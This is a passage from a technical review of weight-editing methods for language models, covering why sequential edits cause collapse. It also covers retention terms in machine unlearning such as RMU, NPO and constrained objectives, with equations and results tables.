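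Ikram and colleagues prove that every edit in AlphaEdit's exact null space also lies in the null space of CrispEdit's curvature matrix, because an edit that leaves a layer's outputs unchanged also leaves the predictions unchanged. However, an edit can change a layer's outputs without changing the predictions. They conclude that AlphaEdit is unnecessarily restrictive. With approximate null spaces, neither method's set of allowed edits necessarily contains the other's, as the table shows. AlphaEdit's default projection is very permissive, and Ikram and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaEdit needs a loose approximation for its edits to succeed.

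The first comparison of the options used a small image classifier, for which the curvature could be calculated exactly. The classifier was trained to recognise handwritten digits and then fine-tuned on pictures of clothing. For a given level of learning on the clothing, projections based on curvature preserved more of the skill with digits than projections based on input covariance. The factored approximation came close to the exact calculation.

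In their language model experiments, Ikram and colleagues inserted 3,000 facts from each of three datasets into Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Many earlier studies give the model the correct beginning of the answer during testing, which makes edits look more successful than they are. Ikram and colleagues let the model write its own answers, with and without a context that framed the prompt as question answering, and had another language model judge them. The table compares AlphaEdit with the sequential version of CrispEdit, which updates its two covariance matrices after each batch so that they also protect earlier edits. IFEval tests instruction following, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

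| Dataset and method | Edits recalled, with context | Without context | MMLU | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| ZsRE, AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| ZsRE, CrispEdit | 71.1 | 72.8 | 67.8 | 70.2 | 74.0 |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 32.9 | 37.5 |
| CounterFact, CrispEdit | 66.5 | 39.1 | 67.9 | 68.5 | 73.0 |
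| WikiBigEdit, AlphaEdit | 72.9 | 73.9 | 58.5 | 61.6 | 58.0 |
| WikiBigEdit, CrispEdit | 66.7 | 40.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 73.0 |

CrispEdit kept the model's general abilities almost intact, while AlphaEdit lowered its MMLU score by 11 to 22 points and its GSM8K score by even more in every case. These drops contradict the stable general performance that Fang and colleagues reported after the same number of edits, although the two teams used different tests and different versions of the model. However, the model recalled more of the new facts on CounterFact and WikiBigEdit with AlphaEdit than with CrispEdit, by a wide margin when there was no context.

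Inserting all 3,000 facts together raised CrispEdit's recall with context to 77–81%. Without context, recall was still only 38% on CounterFact and 28% on WikiBigEdit. The preservation results are more robust. Ikram and colleagues computed the curvature from Wikipedia text, yet the model kept its mathematical ability. 100 reference samples were enough to preserve most of the model's performance, while fine-tuning without projection severely damaged it.

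Yang and colleagues argue that hard cut-offs like CrispEdit's can remove directions that an edit needs, and that a weighted penalty avoids this. CrispEdit's weak recall without context is consistent with that argument, but CrispEdit was not among the twelve methods they compared with FisherEdit. It is therefore unclear whether a weighted penalty on changes to individual weights works better than a hard cut-off that accounts for interactions between them.

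### Patching a whole model by interpolation

A developer can also fine-tune a model without any protection and then undo part of the change. If θ₀ contains the original weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, the patched model uses

θ = θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀), with α between 0 and 1.

The quadratic approximation shows why stopping partway to θ₁ can help. With α = 0.5, off-target KL falls to about a quarter of its value at θ₁. If the loss on the new task is also roughly quadratic along the line and reaches its minimum at θ₁, the halfway point still keeps about three quarters of the improvement.

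Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues proposed this kind of patching in 2022 for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and called it PAINT. On nine tasks where CLIP had performed poorly, patching raised accuracy by 15 to 60 percentage points, while accuracy on the standard ImageNet test stayed within one point of the original. Ilharco and colleagues later developed "task arithmetic", which treats the difference θ₁ − θ₀ as a vector that developers can add to a model or subtract from it. When they fine-tuned a language model on toxic text and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, the original model became less toxic, with little effect on its other predictions.

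Interpolation requires no key statistics or Fisher estimates, and a developer can choose α by testing a few values against a limit on lost capability. But it shrinks the whole change by the same factor, including the parts that do no harm. It also suits gradual improvements on a task better than individual facts, since a model halfway between one that answers "Seattle" and one that answers "Paris" may still answer "Seattle". For a single fact, MEMIT's penalty has the same effect as interpolating between the original model and one edited with ROME, but ROME's edit is already in a direction that disturbs typical keys as little as possible.

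## How repeated weight edits add up to collapse

Keeping a model up to date requires repeated edits, each starting from weights that earlier edits have changed. This practice, called sequential editing, can ruin a model even when each edit looks harmless. In the tests reported in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), the editing methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after 2,000 sequential edits, and the edited models lost both new facts and general language ability. Batch editing, which writes the facts together, still worked after 10,000 edits.

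### The norm feedback loop

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, traced collapse to weights that grow faster the larger they become. Let ‖W‖² be the sum of the squares of all entries in the edited matrix. In the simplest version of ROME, which ignores the key covariance C, an edit changes only how W acts along the new key k. Before the edit, that part of the matrix contributes ‖v_old‖²/‖k‖² to the sum, where v_old = Wk is the value already stored. Afterwards it contributes ‖v_new‖²/‖k‖², and the rest of the matrix stays the same. For the n-th edit, therefore,

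‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖².

Replacing a value of length 3 with one of length 5, at a key of length 2, adds (25 − 9)/4 = 4 to the squared norm of the weight matrix. With C included, the same equation holds for the average squared length of the layer's output over typical keys, with kᵀC⁻¹k in place of ‖k‖². So ROME keeps each edit's disturbance to ordinary outputs small, but those outputs still get longer on average whenever new values are longer than the old ones.

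Larger weights also produce larger new values. The old value Wk grows with W, and the new value is the old one plus a correction found by gradient descent. Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured both during sequential editing. Each squared length rose roughly in proportion to ‖W‖², but the slope was steeper for new values (s_new) than for old ones (s_old). Key lengths barely changed, so 1/‖k‖² is close to a constant K. Each edit then multiplies the expected squared norm by about

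R = 1 + K(s_new − s_old),

apart from a constant term, and the norm grows exponentially. The steeper slope is a measured fact that the theory takes as given. One likely reason for it is that later layers normalise their input, so a longer state needs a longer correction to turn it through the same angle.

Suppose the squared norm grows by 0.1% per edit. The table compares this with adding 0.1% of the original squared norm each time, as would happen if larger weights did not lead to larger increases.

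| Edits | Squared norm, growing by 0.1% of its current size | Squared norm, growing by 0.1% of its original size |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 times the original | 2 times |
| 2,000 | 7.4 times | 3 times |
| 5,000 | 148 times | 6 times |

With compounding, the norm itself is about 12 times its original size after 5,000 edits.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues edited Llama 3 and GPT-J with MEMIT, one fact at a time, and the norm grew almost exponentially, as the theory predicts. Other measurements also show growth, but it is not always exponential. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, used MEMIT to edit GPT-J in batches of 100. The norm of one edited matrix grew 53-fold over the first 2,000 edits, from 106 to 5,590, but only another 3.7-fold over the next 8,000.

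Repeated editing can increase a model's weights far more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, found that the sum of the absolute weights in GPT-2 XL's edited layer rose by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT. Fine-tuning changed that sum by at most 0.27% in the layers they checked.

Runaway growth in the norms of the edited matrices can't be the only cause of collapse, however. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B, these norms grew more than tenfold with MEMIT but only doubled with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit also breaks that model after enough edits.

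### Norm anchoring

Liu, Zhu and colleagues break the loop by giving every new value the same length τ before writing it:

v_new → τ · v_new / ‖v_new‖.

They set τ to the root-mean-square length of the values from 1,000 trial edits on the original model. If the matrix grows until an old value is longer than τ, overwriting that value makes the matrix smaller. Under the same measured relationships, the expected squared norm approaches a fixed limit.

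They added this step to four editors: MEMIT, AlphaEdit, and two methods that restrict each update, PRUNE and RECT. They edited Llama 3 8B one fact at a time and recorded a collapse at the first checkpoint where the combined score for efficacy, generalisation and specificity was 60 or lower.

| Editor | Edits before collapse | With norm anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 |
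| RECT | 400 | 1,400 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | No collapse in 20,877 |

Averaged over the four editors and three scores, anchoring raised edit success from 51.9% to 89.3%. That comparison uses the checkpoint at which each unanchored editor had just collapsed, so it measures how well anchoring delays failure more than how well it works by the end of a long run. At the end of the 20,877-edit run, AlphaEdit had 98.0% efficacy, 82.7% generalisation and 60.4% specificity with anchoring, compared with 66.3%, 58.8% and 50.0% without it. The unedited model's specificity was 89.8%, so even the anchored version had changed many answers about similar subjects.

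Anchoring doesn't seem to work by weakening the edits. In tests of 1,000 separate edits, each starting from the original model, MEMIT's efficacy was 98.2% with or without it. The exact length matters little, since varying τ from 4.6 to 6.0 changed AlphaEdit's combined score after 4,000 edits by less than one point. But even with anchoring, MEMIT collapsed after 1,500 edits, which suggests edits can damage one another even when the values they write stay the same length.

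### Leaks that point the same way

AlphaEdit is meant to prevent this interference by leaving the outputs for a set of protected keys unchanged. Those keys have no exact null space, so each edit slightly changes their outputs. In their work on BetaEdit, Liu and colleagues measured the total change as the distance between the original and current outputs. In Llama 3 8B, this distance grew over 2,000 edits with AlphaEdit and was often larger than with MEMIT, which keeps the preservation penalty that AlphaEdit drops.

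Small weight changes add up faster the more their directions agree. The sum of n changes of length 1 has length n if they all point the same way, and √n if they are at right angles to one another. For 10,000 edits, those lengths are 10,000 and 100.

Including past edits in the penalty moves the changes towards the second case. For one new key k and a required output change r, MEMIT's update becomes

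D = r kᵀ (kkᵀ + H + λC)⁻¹,

where H is the sum of kkᵀ over all earlier edits. Suppose λC is the identity matrix, ten earlier edits all used the key (1, 0), and the new key is (1, 1). Without H, the update is r times (0.33, 0.33), so the old key receives a third of the change. With H, it is r times (0.04, 0.48). The update is about as long as before, but it has moved almost entirely into the coordinate that the earlier edits didn't use. In exchange, it writes 52% of the required change for the new key instead of 67%.

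This explains why protecting past edits also protects unrelated abilities. When successive updates overlap less, the total change to the matrix is smaller, and so is the leak it can cause. Liu and colleagues prove that the total change is smaller with H than without it if no two updates pull in opposing directions. They also found that replacing the past keys with random ones, or doubling λ, reduced the drift somewhat but worsened editing performance.

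The original AlphaEdit already includes past edits in its objective. BetaEdit adds back the penalty on the protected keys and recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits so that it also covers the keys of past edits. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact for Llama 3 8B, with one fact per update and past edits included in every method's penalty. This measure of efficacy is stricter than in most studies because the new answer must be the model's most likely output.

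| Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
| BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |

MEMIT's lead over AlphaEdit at 5,000 edits is good evidence that the leak matters, since MEMIT has no projection but does penalise changes to protected keys. Removing either of BetaEdit's additions also reduced efficacy to zero by 5,000 edits. The leak did far less harm in GPT-J, where AlphaEdit still reached 82.6% after 10,000 edits and BetaEdit 86.0%. BetaEdit doesn't prevent all the damage in Llama 3, where the share of unrelated questions that the model answered correctly fell from 21.8% before editing to 10.2% after 10,000 edits.

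The assumption that updates don't oppose each other is reasonable when every edit is about a different subject, as in the standard datasets. It can fail when several edits share a subject, or when the key comes from a common word instead of the subject's name. When Liu and colleagues took keys from the last token of the prompt, often a word such as "is", efficacy was only 54.7% after 300 edits, and the model was useless by 2,000.

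The damage can also depend heavily on which keys are protected. In *Moir* (2026), AlphaEdit with keys from Wikipedia text reduced Qwen3's scores on mathematics and programming tests almost to zero, while a different set of keys kept them near their original level. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 were stable with either set.

### Damage to a matrix's main directions

Zhang and colleagues asked which parts of a matrix the edits disturb. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple terms,

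W = Σ σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ.

Each term takes the part of the input along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and writes the result along uᵢ. The team rebuilt MLP matrices in Llama 3 8B from only the largest terms, whose σᵢ made up 5% of the total. The model kept about 63% of its performance on four tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Some of that performance may come from guessing, because these tasks offer only two or three answers. Random changes of a fixed size also did much more harm along the directions with the largest σᵢ than along those with the smallest.

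They then made 2,000 edits with MEMIT in 20 rounds of 100. Performance held for about ten rounds but had almost vanished by the twentieth. By that point, the main directions of the edited matrix were nearly at right angles to those of the original matrix.

REVIVE tries to prevent this collapse by filtering the updates that another editor produces. It writes an update as Σ aᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ, where uᵢ and vⱼ are the left and right singular vectors of the original weight matrix, and sets aᵢⱼ to zero whenever uᵢ or vⱼ corresponds to one of the k largest singular values. With three directions on each side and k = 1, this removes five of the nine coefficients. The filter needs no sample of protected keys because it depends only on the original weights.

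REVIVE raised MEMIT's efficacy from 62.3% to 95.6% and its specificity from 48.1% to 62.2%, measured after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in batches of 100. Across the editors tested, models edited with REVIVE kept an average of 86% of their original GLUE performance. Without REVIVE, performance on these tasks had collapsed by 3,000 edits with MEMIT and after 8,000 with AlphaEdit.

REVIVE also limits how much the weights grow, so these results don't establish that protecting the main directions is what helps. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the norm had risen from 106 to 163 with REVIVE, compared with 20,947 with MEMIT alone. The matrix edited with MEMIT alone consists almost entirely of what the edits added, so its main directions would have to be new. The rotation that Zhang and colleagues observed and the norm growth that Liu, Zhu and colleagues describe may therefore be largely the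 same change.

Evidence suggests that weak directions are vulnerable too. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) studies hidden states instead of weight matrices, and finds that hidden states are fragile in directions along which they normally vary very little. Even a small edit is large compared with the usual signal in these directions, which drift rapidly as edits accumulate. Keeping edits out of a matrix's main directions may therefore move some of the damage elsewhere.

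### Normalising across edits

Some editors work from gradients instead of target values. For each fact, they compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the edited layer's output, then solve a regression with a size penalty to turn the gradients into a weight change. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, noticed that two such editors that survive long sequences, UltraEdit and RLEdit, share a step they call lifelong normalisation. It standardises each coordinate of the gradient,

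g → (g − m) / σ,

using a mean m and standard deviation σ that the editor updates with every batch.

Subtracting the running mean from each gradient removes the part that all edits share. If one coordinate of the gradient is 9, 10 and 11 for three facts, the values add up to 30. With a running mean of 10 subtracted, they become −1, 0 and 1, which add up to zero. Dividing by the standard deviation σ then keeps the typical size of these values constant even if the gradients grow.

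Ma and colleagues prove that the expected size of each update is then bounded and that updates for unrelated facts become nearly perpendicular. The proof assumes that the distribution of gradients changes more and more slowly. They argue that small updates help maintain this slowing, which in turn keeps m and σ accurate. The result does not bound the sum of the updates, which can still grow like the square root of the number of updates.

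Surprisingly, edits in the second half of a sequence succeeded more often when the editor had already made those in the first half. The theory explains this too, since the editor presumably had better estimates of m and σ by then. Ma and colleagues therefore added a warm-up stage to UltraEdit, along with a fuller normalisation that accounts for correlations between coordinates, and called the result StableEdit. They tested it on Llama 3 8B with 500,000 edits in batches of 100, using real changes to the Wikidata database. StableEdit's efficacy was 72.4% and UltraEdit's was 69.0%, compared with 24.9% for the unedited model. On another dataset, they went up to 2 million edits.

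Removing the normalisation from StableEdit cut its efficacy in Mistral 7B from 78.9% to 39.1% after 20,000 edits. The unedited model also scored 39.1%, and its other scores were nearly the same too, so the edits had almost no effect without normalisation. Ma and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but the edits did not destroy the model. Measurements in GPT-J support the theory more directly, since consecutive updates were almost perpendicular with normalisation and far from perpendicular without it.

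### One fact per update or a hundred

These studies disagree widely about how many edits a model can take, partly because they count edits differently. Both Liu and colleagues and Liu, Zhu and colleagues updated the weights once per fact, while Zhang and colleagues and Ma and colleagues updated them once per 100 facts. The table gives AlphaEdit's efficacy in versions of Llama 3 8B on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset.

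| Study | Facts per update | Total facts | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (BetaEdit) | 1 | 10,000 | 0% |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues (norm anchoring) | 1 | 19,086 | 22.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues (REVIVE) | 100 | 10,000 | 90.6% |
| Ma and colleagues (StableEdit) | 100 | About 20,000 | 86.1% |

Differences in code and settings may explain part of the gap, but editing in batches should work better than editing one fact at a time. With batches of 100, writing 10,000 facts takes 100 updates instead of 10,000. The editor also fits all the facts in a batch together, so they can't overwrite one another. A developer who has to correct errors as they come in can't expect the results these methods achieve in batches.

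### Repeating AlphaEdit beyond 3,000 edits

Applying edits in batches doesn't protect AlphaEdit from collapse on every dataset. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran the official code on CounterFact in batches of 100. After 2,000 edits, their efficacy, generalisation and specificity scores closely matched those Fang and colleagues published for the same three models. Performance was stable up to about 3,000 edits, the largest number in the original tests. They then continued to 10,000 edits.

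| Model | Efficacy, 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

A score near 50% on this measure is no better than chance. General abilities also declined. Llama 3 8B's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The model's score on XSTest, which checks whether it refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

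The partial recoveries are hard to explain. GPT-J's score after 10,000 edits covers all 10,000 facts, so at least 95% of the first 5,000 must have been correct by then, although fewer than half were correct after 5,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the model recovered or the evaluation went wrong. For GPT-J, an error at 5,000 edits seems more likely given the results of other studies. Liu and colleagues measured 95.9% efficacy for AlphaEdit after 5,000 edits, using a stricter test and one fact per update, and Liu, Zhu and colleagues saw no collapse before 17,000 edits. The GPT-J scores for generalisation and specificity after 10,000 edits also agree closely with those of Zhang and colleagues.

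The other studies support an eventual collapse for Llama 3 8B but differ on when it happens. All four models score close to 50% at 5,000 edits, which could reflect a shared limit, as Suresh and Hariharan suggest, or a shared fault in the evaluation.

AlphaEdit also failed much earlier in one newer model, Gemma 2 2B. After 2,000 edits, its efficacy was only 45.3% in Gemma, compared with 99.8% in Qwen2.5 3B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is Gemma's extra normalisation step after each MLP, which rescales the edit's contribution before it reaches the residual stream.

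Even in the successful runs of 2,000 edits, the edited models wrote incoherent text. The main scores, for efficacy, generalisation and specificity, still looked fine because they only compare the probabilities of given answers. Part of the cause was probably the official code's text generator, which appeared to mishandle batches of prompts with different lengths. Replacing it seemed to fix the unedited models' output, but the edited models' output remained incoherent. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edits had damaged the models' ability to write or the code had another fault.

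## Retention terms in machine unlearning

Machine unlearning has to suppress a whole body of material, such as private records or hazardous virology, whereas a factual edit replaces a single stored answer. The forgetting step does not protect the model's other abilities, so preserving them depends largely on the retention term, the part of the training objective that covers the retain set.

### The two-part objective

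Most methods use a penalty with a fixed weight:

minimise F(θ) + α · R(θ).

The forget loss F falls as the model, with weights θ, gets worse on the forget set, and the coefficient α scales the retention loss R.

The standard for success depends on the reason for unlearning. When the aim is to delete someone's data, the ideal result is the model that training from scratch without that data would have produced. Retraining is usually too expensive, but researchers do it on small problems for comparison. The retrained model is a fairer baseline for collateral damage than the original model, because it too would do slightly worse on examples related to the deleted data. When the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge, researchers usually have no retrained model, so they look for low scores on hazardous questions and unchanged scores elsewhere.

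### RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a widely used method. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions that test for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security.

RMU acts on the activations at one chosen layer. Let h(x) be the current model's activation on a text x, h₀(x) the original model's activation, and u a random vector of length one, which stays fixed during training. The two losses are

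F = E‖h(x) − c·u‖², averaged over forget texts, and

R = E‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖², averaged over retain texts.

The first loss pulls the activations for all forget texts towards the same meaningless point, c·u, so later layers lose the information that distinguished those texts. The second keeps activations on retain texts close to their original values. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. The first version of the paper described an earlier method, CUT, with the same retention loss but a different target. CUT pushed activations on forget texts along the difference between the model's states for a prompt that called it a novice in a hazardous subject and one that called it an expert.

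*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) gives c = 7.5 and α = 1,200 as the usual settings for Zephyr 7B, a chat model. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant called adaptive RMU, which sets c based on the length of the activation on the forget text. It does this for the same reason that steering strength is best measured relative to the length of the residual stream.

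A simplified case shows how the two terms balance. Suppose training moves the activation on forget texts by a distance m towards a target that is c away, and that shared weights drag the activation on retain texts along by s·m. The objective is then (m − c)² + αs²m², which is smallest at

m = c / (1 + αs²).

With α = 1,200 and an overlap s of 0.01, the forget activation covers 89% of the distance. With an overlap of 0.1, it covers only 8%, because the retention term blocks almost all of the forgetting. Lowering α would allow more forgetting but also more damage to the retain texts.

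### Activations, predictions or training loss

RMU's retention term penalizes the squared distance between the edited model's activations and the original model's at a chosen layer, measured on the retain set. RMU only updates weights at or before that layer, so if the activations there match exactly, the predictions match too. However, squared distance weights all directions equally, even though changes in some directions affect predictions more than others. Fisher weighting addresses this problem.

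A second kind of retention loss compares predictions directly, using the KL divergence between the original and current models on retain texts. The order of the two distributions varies between methods. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) puts the original model first, which gives a larger penalty when the current model assigns low probability to tokens that were likely under the original. KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few badly changed predictions can dominate the average. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

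The third option is to keep training on the retain set with the ordinary loss. This needs no copy of the original model, but it doesn't train the model to stay the same. Suppose the original model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is the actual next token. The gradient of the training loss with respect to the three tokens' logits is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), so training raises the first token's probability above 0.7. The gradient of the KL divergence is zero at this point, because the model being trained still gives the same probabilities as the original.

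Such pushes mostly cancel out over a large and varied retain set if the model's probabilities are accurate, but they can cause overfitting on a small set that the model sees several times. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami et al., 2025) makes this criticism and adds that lowering the retain loss is unnecessary when the original model already does well on the retain data. The advantage of the training loss is that it can repair abilities during unlearning, whereas a matching loss also preserves the original model's mistakes.

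### Why gradient ascent destroys models

The simplest forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. Minimizing it is gradient ascent on the ordinary loss, which makes the text in the forget set less and less probable. If p is the probability of the correct next token, the forget loss is ln p, which has no lower limit as p approaches zero. Training can therefore always reduce the loss further by moving the model further from the original.

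The size of the steps makes this worse. The derivative of ln p with respect to the token's score is 1 − p, which shrinks as the model improves in ordinary training, so learning slows down. Gradient ascent lowers p, so the derivative grows towards 1 and the push is strongest on examples the model has already forgotten.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied the resulting collapse on TOFU, a dataset of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs about each. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 and then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. They measured forgetting with a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one trained only on the remaining authors, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This criterion is lenient because the models may still differ when the test detects no difference.

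Gradient ascent improved forgetting only briefly before the model began to write gibberish. On the 1% task, forgetting peaked at the sixth training step and then got sharply worse, even when training loss on the retain set was added. On the 10% task, gradient ascent never reached the 0.05 threshold, either alone or with a training loss or KL penalty on the retain set. A retention term can therefore fail because of the forget term it has to balance.

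### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed a forget loss that weakens as forgetting succeeds. They derived it from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, by keeping only the rejected ones. For an answer with probability π under the current model and π₀ under the original, negative preference optimisation (NPO) minimises

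(2/β) · ln( 1 + (π/π₀)^β ).

This can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by the weight

2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β),

which starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. The constant β determines how quickly.

| Answer's probability relative to the original | Weight, β = 1 | Weight, β = 0.1 | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 1 |
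| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | about 0 | 0.18 | 1 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks because π is the probability of a whole answer. If each of ten tokens becomes ten times less likely, the ratio falls to 10⁻¹⁰. As β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

Once an answer is very improbable, the weight is roughly proportional to (π/π₀)^β, so each further reduction takes more steps than the last. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that, for a logistic-regression model whose inputs barely overlap, the distance from the starting parameters grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent and keeps growing under NPO, but only logarithmically.

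On the 10% task, NPO combined with training loss on the retain set was the only method that reached the forgetting threshold while keeping most of the model's general performance. It answered questions about forgotten authors with fluent but wrong sentences. Raising the weight of the retention term from 0 to 5 steadily improved general performance, while forgetting improved up to a weight of 2 and then declined. The retention term probably helps forgetting because the standard of comparison is a model that never saw the deleted authors. Such a model would still write normal sentences about them, and the retention term preserves that ability. Zhang, Lin and colleagues needed a weight of 5 to remove 50% of the authors and 12 to remove 90%.

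### Setting a hard limit on the retain loss

A fixed α is hard to choose, since the right value depends on the model, the data and the amount to forget. Entesari and colleagues instead minimise F under a hard limit, R(θ) ≤ ε, where R is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. Their forget loss is the squared gap between the highest score in the vocabulary and the average score. It reaches zero only when all tokens have the same score, so it has a definite end point, unlike gradient ascent. Their algorithm finds the weight λ on the retain loss while it trains:

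1. Measure the original model's retain loss and set ε slightly above it, at (1 + a) times that value.
2. Train for a few epochs on F + λR with λ fixed at a starting value.
3. Take one batch from each dataset and make one gradient step on F + λ(R − ε), changing only the model's weights.
4. Replace λ with λ + η(R − ε), or with zero if that is negative, where η is a step size. Return to step 3 with the next batches.

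Suppose the original retain loss is 0.50 and a is 0.1, so the limit is 0.55. If λ is 1, η is 2 and the retain loss has risen to 0.75, λ increases to 1.4, which gives the retain loss more weight in the next steps. If the loss then falls to 0.45 and stays there, λ drops by 0.2 per batch and reaches zero after seven batches. Training then optimizes only the forgetting objective until the retain loss exceeds the limit again.

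The table shows results on TOFU with Llama 3.1 8B and on BBC news articles with Llama 2 7B. The news scores measure how much the model's answers overlap with reference texts, so the score on forgotten articles should be low.

| Model | TOFU: general performance | TOFU: forgetting | News: retained articles | News: forgotten articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.628 | 0.013 | 0.555 | 0.610 |
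| Retrained without the forget set | 0.649 | 0.693 | 0.560 | 0.250 |
| NPO | 0.652 | 0.739 | 0.455 | 0.318 |
| RMU | 0.657 | 0.900 | 0.460 | 0.418 |
| Hard limit | 0.725 | 0.960 | 0.397 | 0.290 |

On TOFU, the hard limit scored best on both general performance and forgetting. But its forgetting score was far above the retrained model's, so it overshot the stricter goal of imitating retraining. Entesari and colleagues gave every competing method a retention weight of 1, and tuning that weight might have narrowed the hard limit's lead.

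On the news articles, the hard limit made the model forget more than NPO and RMU did, but also retain less. The score on retained articles fell from 0.555 to 0.397, the lowest of the five unlearning methods compared on that model. One possible reason is that the algorithm doesn't strictly enforce its limit. It reacts to violations after they happen, and its mathematical guarantee requires losses that are convex in the weights, which a neural network's are not. Another possible reason is that the average training loss stayed within the limit while the answers got worse. With Llama 2 13B, the score on retained articles rose slightly, from 0.430 to 0.452.

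A test from research on limiting harm during fine-tuning supports the first concern. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) compares an algorithm of this reactive kind, borrowed from constrained unlearning, with one designed to keep harm within the limit throughout training. Models trained with each algorithm learned the tasks about equally well, but the second algorithm led to less harm on two of three tasks.

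Other methods put the constraint on forgetting. *SAUL* (2026) minimises the retain loss throughout and requires the forget loss to reach a set level, after which it stops pushing the model to forget. *Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) minimises KL divergence from the original model while requiring a set separation from the unwanted material. For image generators, this gave a better trade-off between forgetting and retention than a fixed penalty.

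### How much the model's knowledge overlaps

In the simplified RMU example, the overlap s between forget and retain texts determined how much the model could forget for a given amount of collateral damage. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether overlap has this effect in real models by varying it during training. They trained six 254-million-parameter language models on English Wikipedia, about 3.7% of which was on biology.

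In each transformer block, the researchers reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. For part of training, biology articles updated only the reserved heads and neurons, and the researchers switched these off for a tenth of the other articles so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. This part made up 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training across the six models. More of this training moved the models' final states on biology and non-biology articles further apart on three measures of distance.

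The team then made every model forget biology with three methods, each of which included a retention term: a weighted form of gradient ascent, RMU, and a method that maximises the distance between the new weights and the old ones. They compared how much retain loss had risen in each model once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. Under gradient ascent and RMU, this rise was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the model with ordinary training. Under the third method it was about 1.3 times smaller, and the error margins overlapped.

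This is much stronger evidence for the effect of overlap than a comparison between datasets would be, because all six models used the same data and unlearning methods. It doesn't isolate overlap completely, because the special training also concentrates biology in a few known components, which may by itself make that knowledge easier to remove. The models are also tiny by current standards.

Changing the unlearning method can also reduce the loss of general ability. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.8% on MMLU after RMU removed its computer-security knowledge. Removing the dominant components from the forgetting gradient before each update raised that score to 64.1%, with almost the same accuracy on the forgotten questions (28.0% against 28.7%).

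### Damage close to the forget set

Overlap also varies from one retained example to another. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, show what this implies in linear regression, where a model with weights θ predicts the value x·θ for an input x. Suppose the model has to forget one example, with input x_f, by gradient ascent on its squared error. If the prediction error on that example is r_f, each step of size η changes the weights by 2η r_f x_f. This has two effects:

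r_f → (1 + 2η‖x_f‖²) · r_f, and

r_q → r_q + 2η (x_q·x_f) · r_f,

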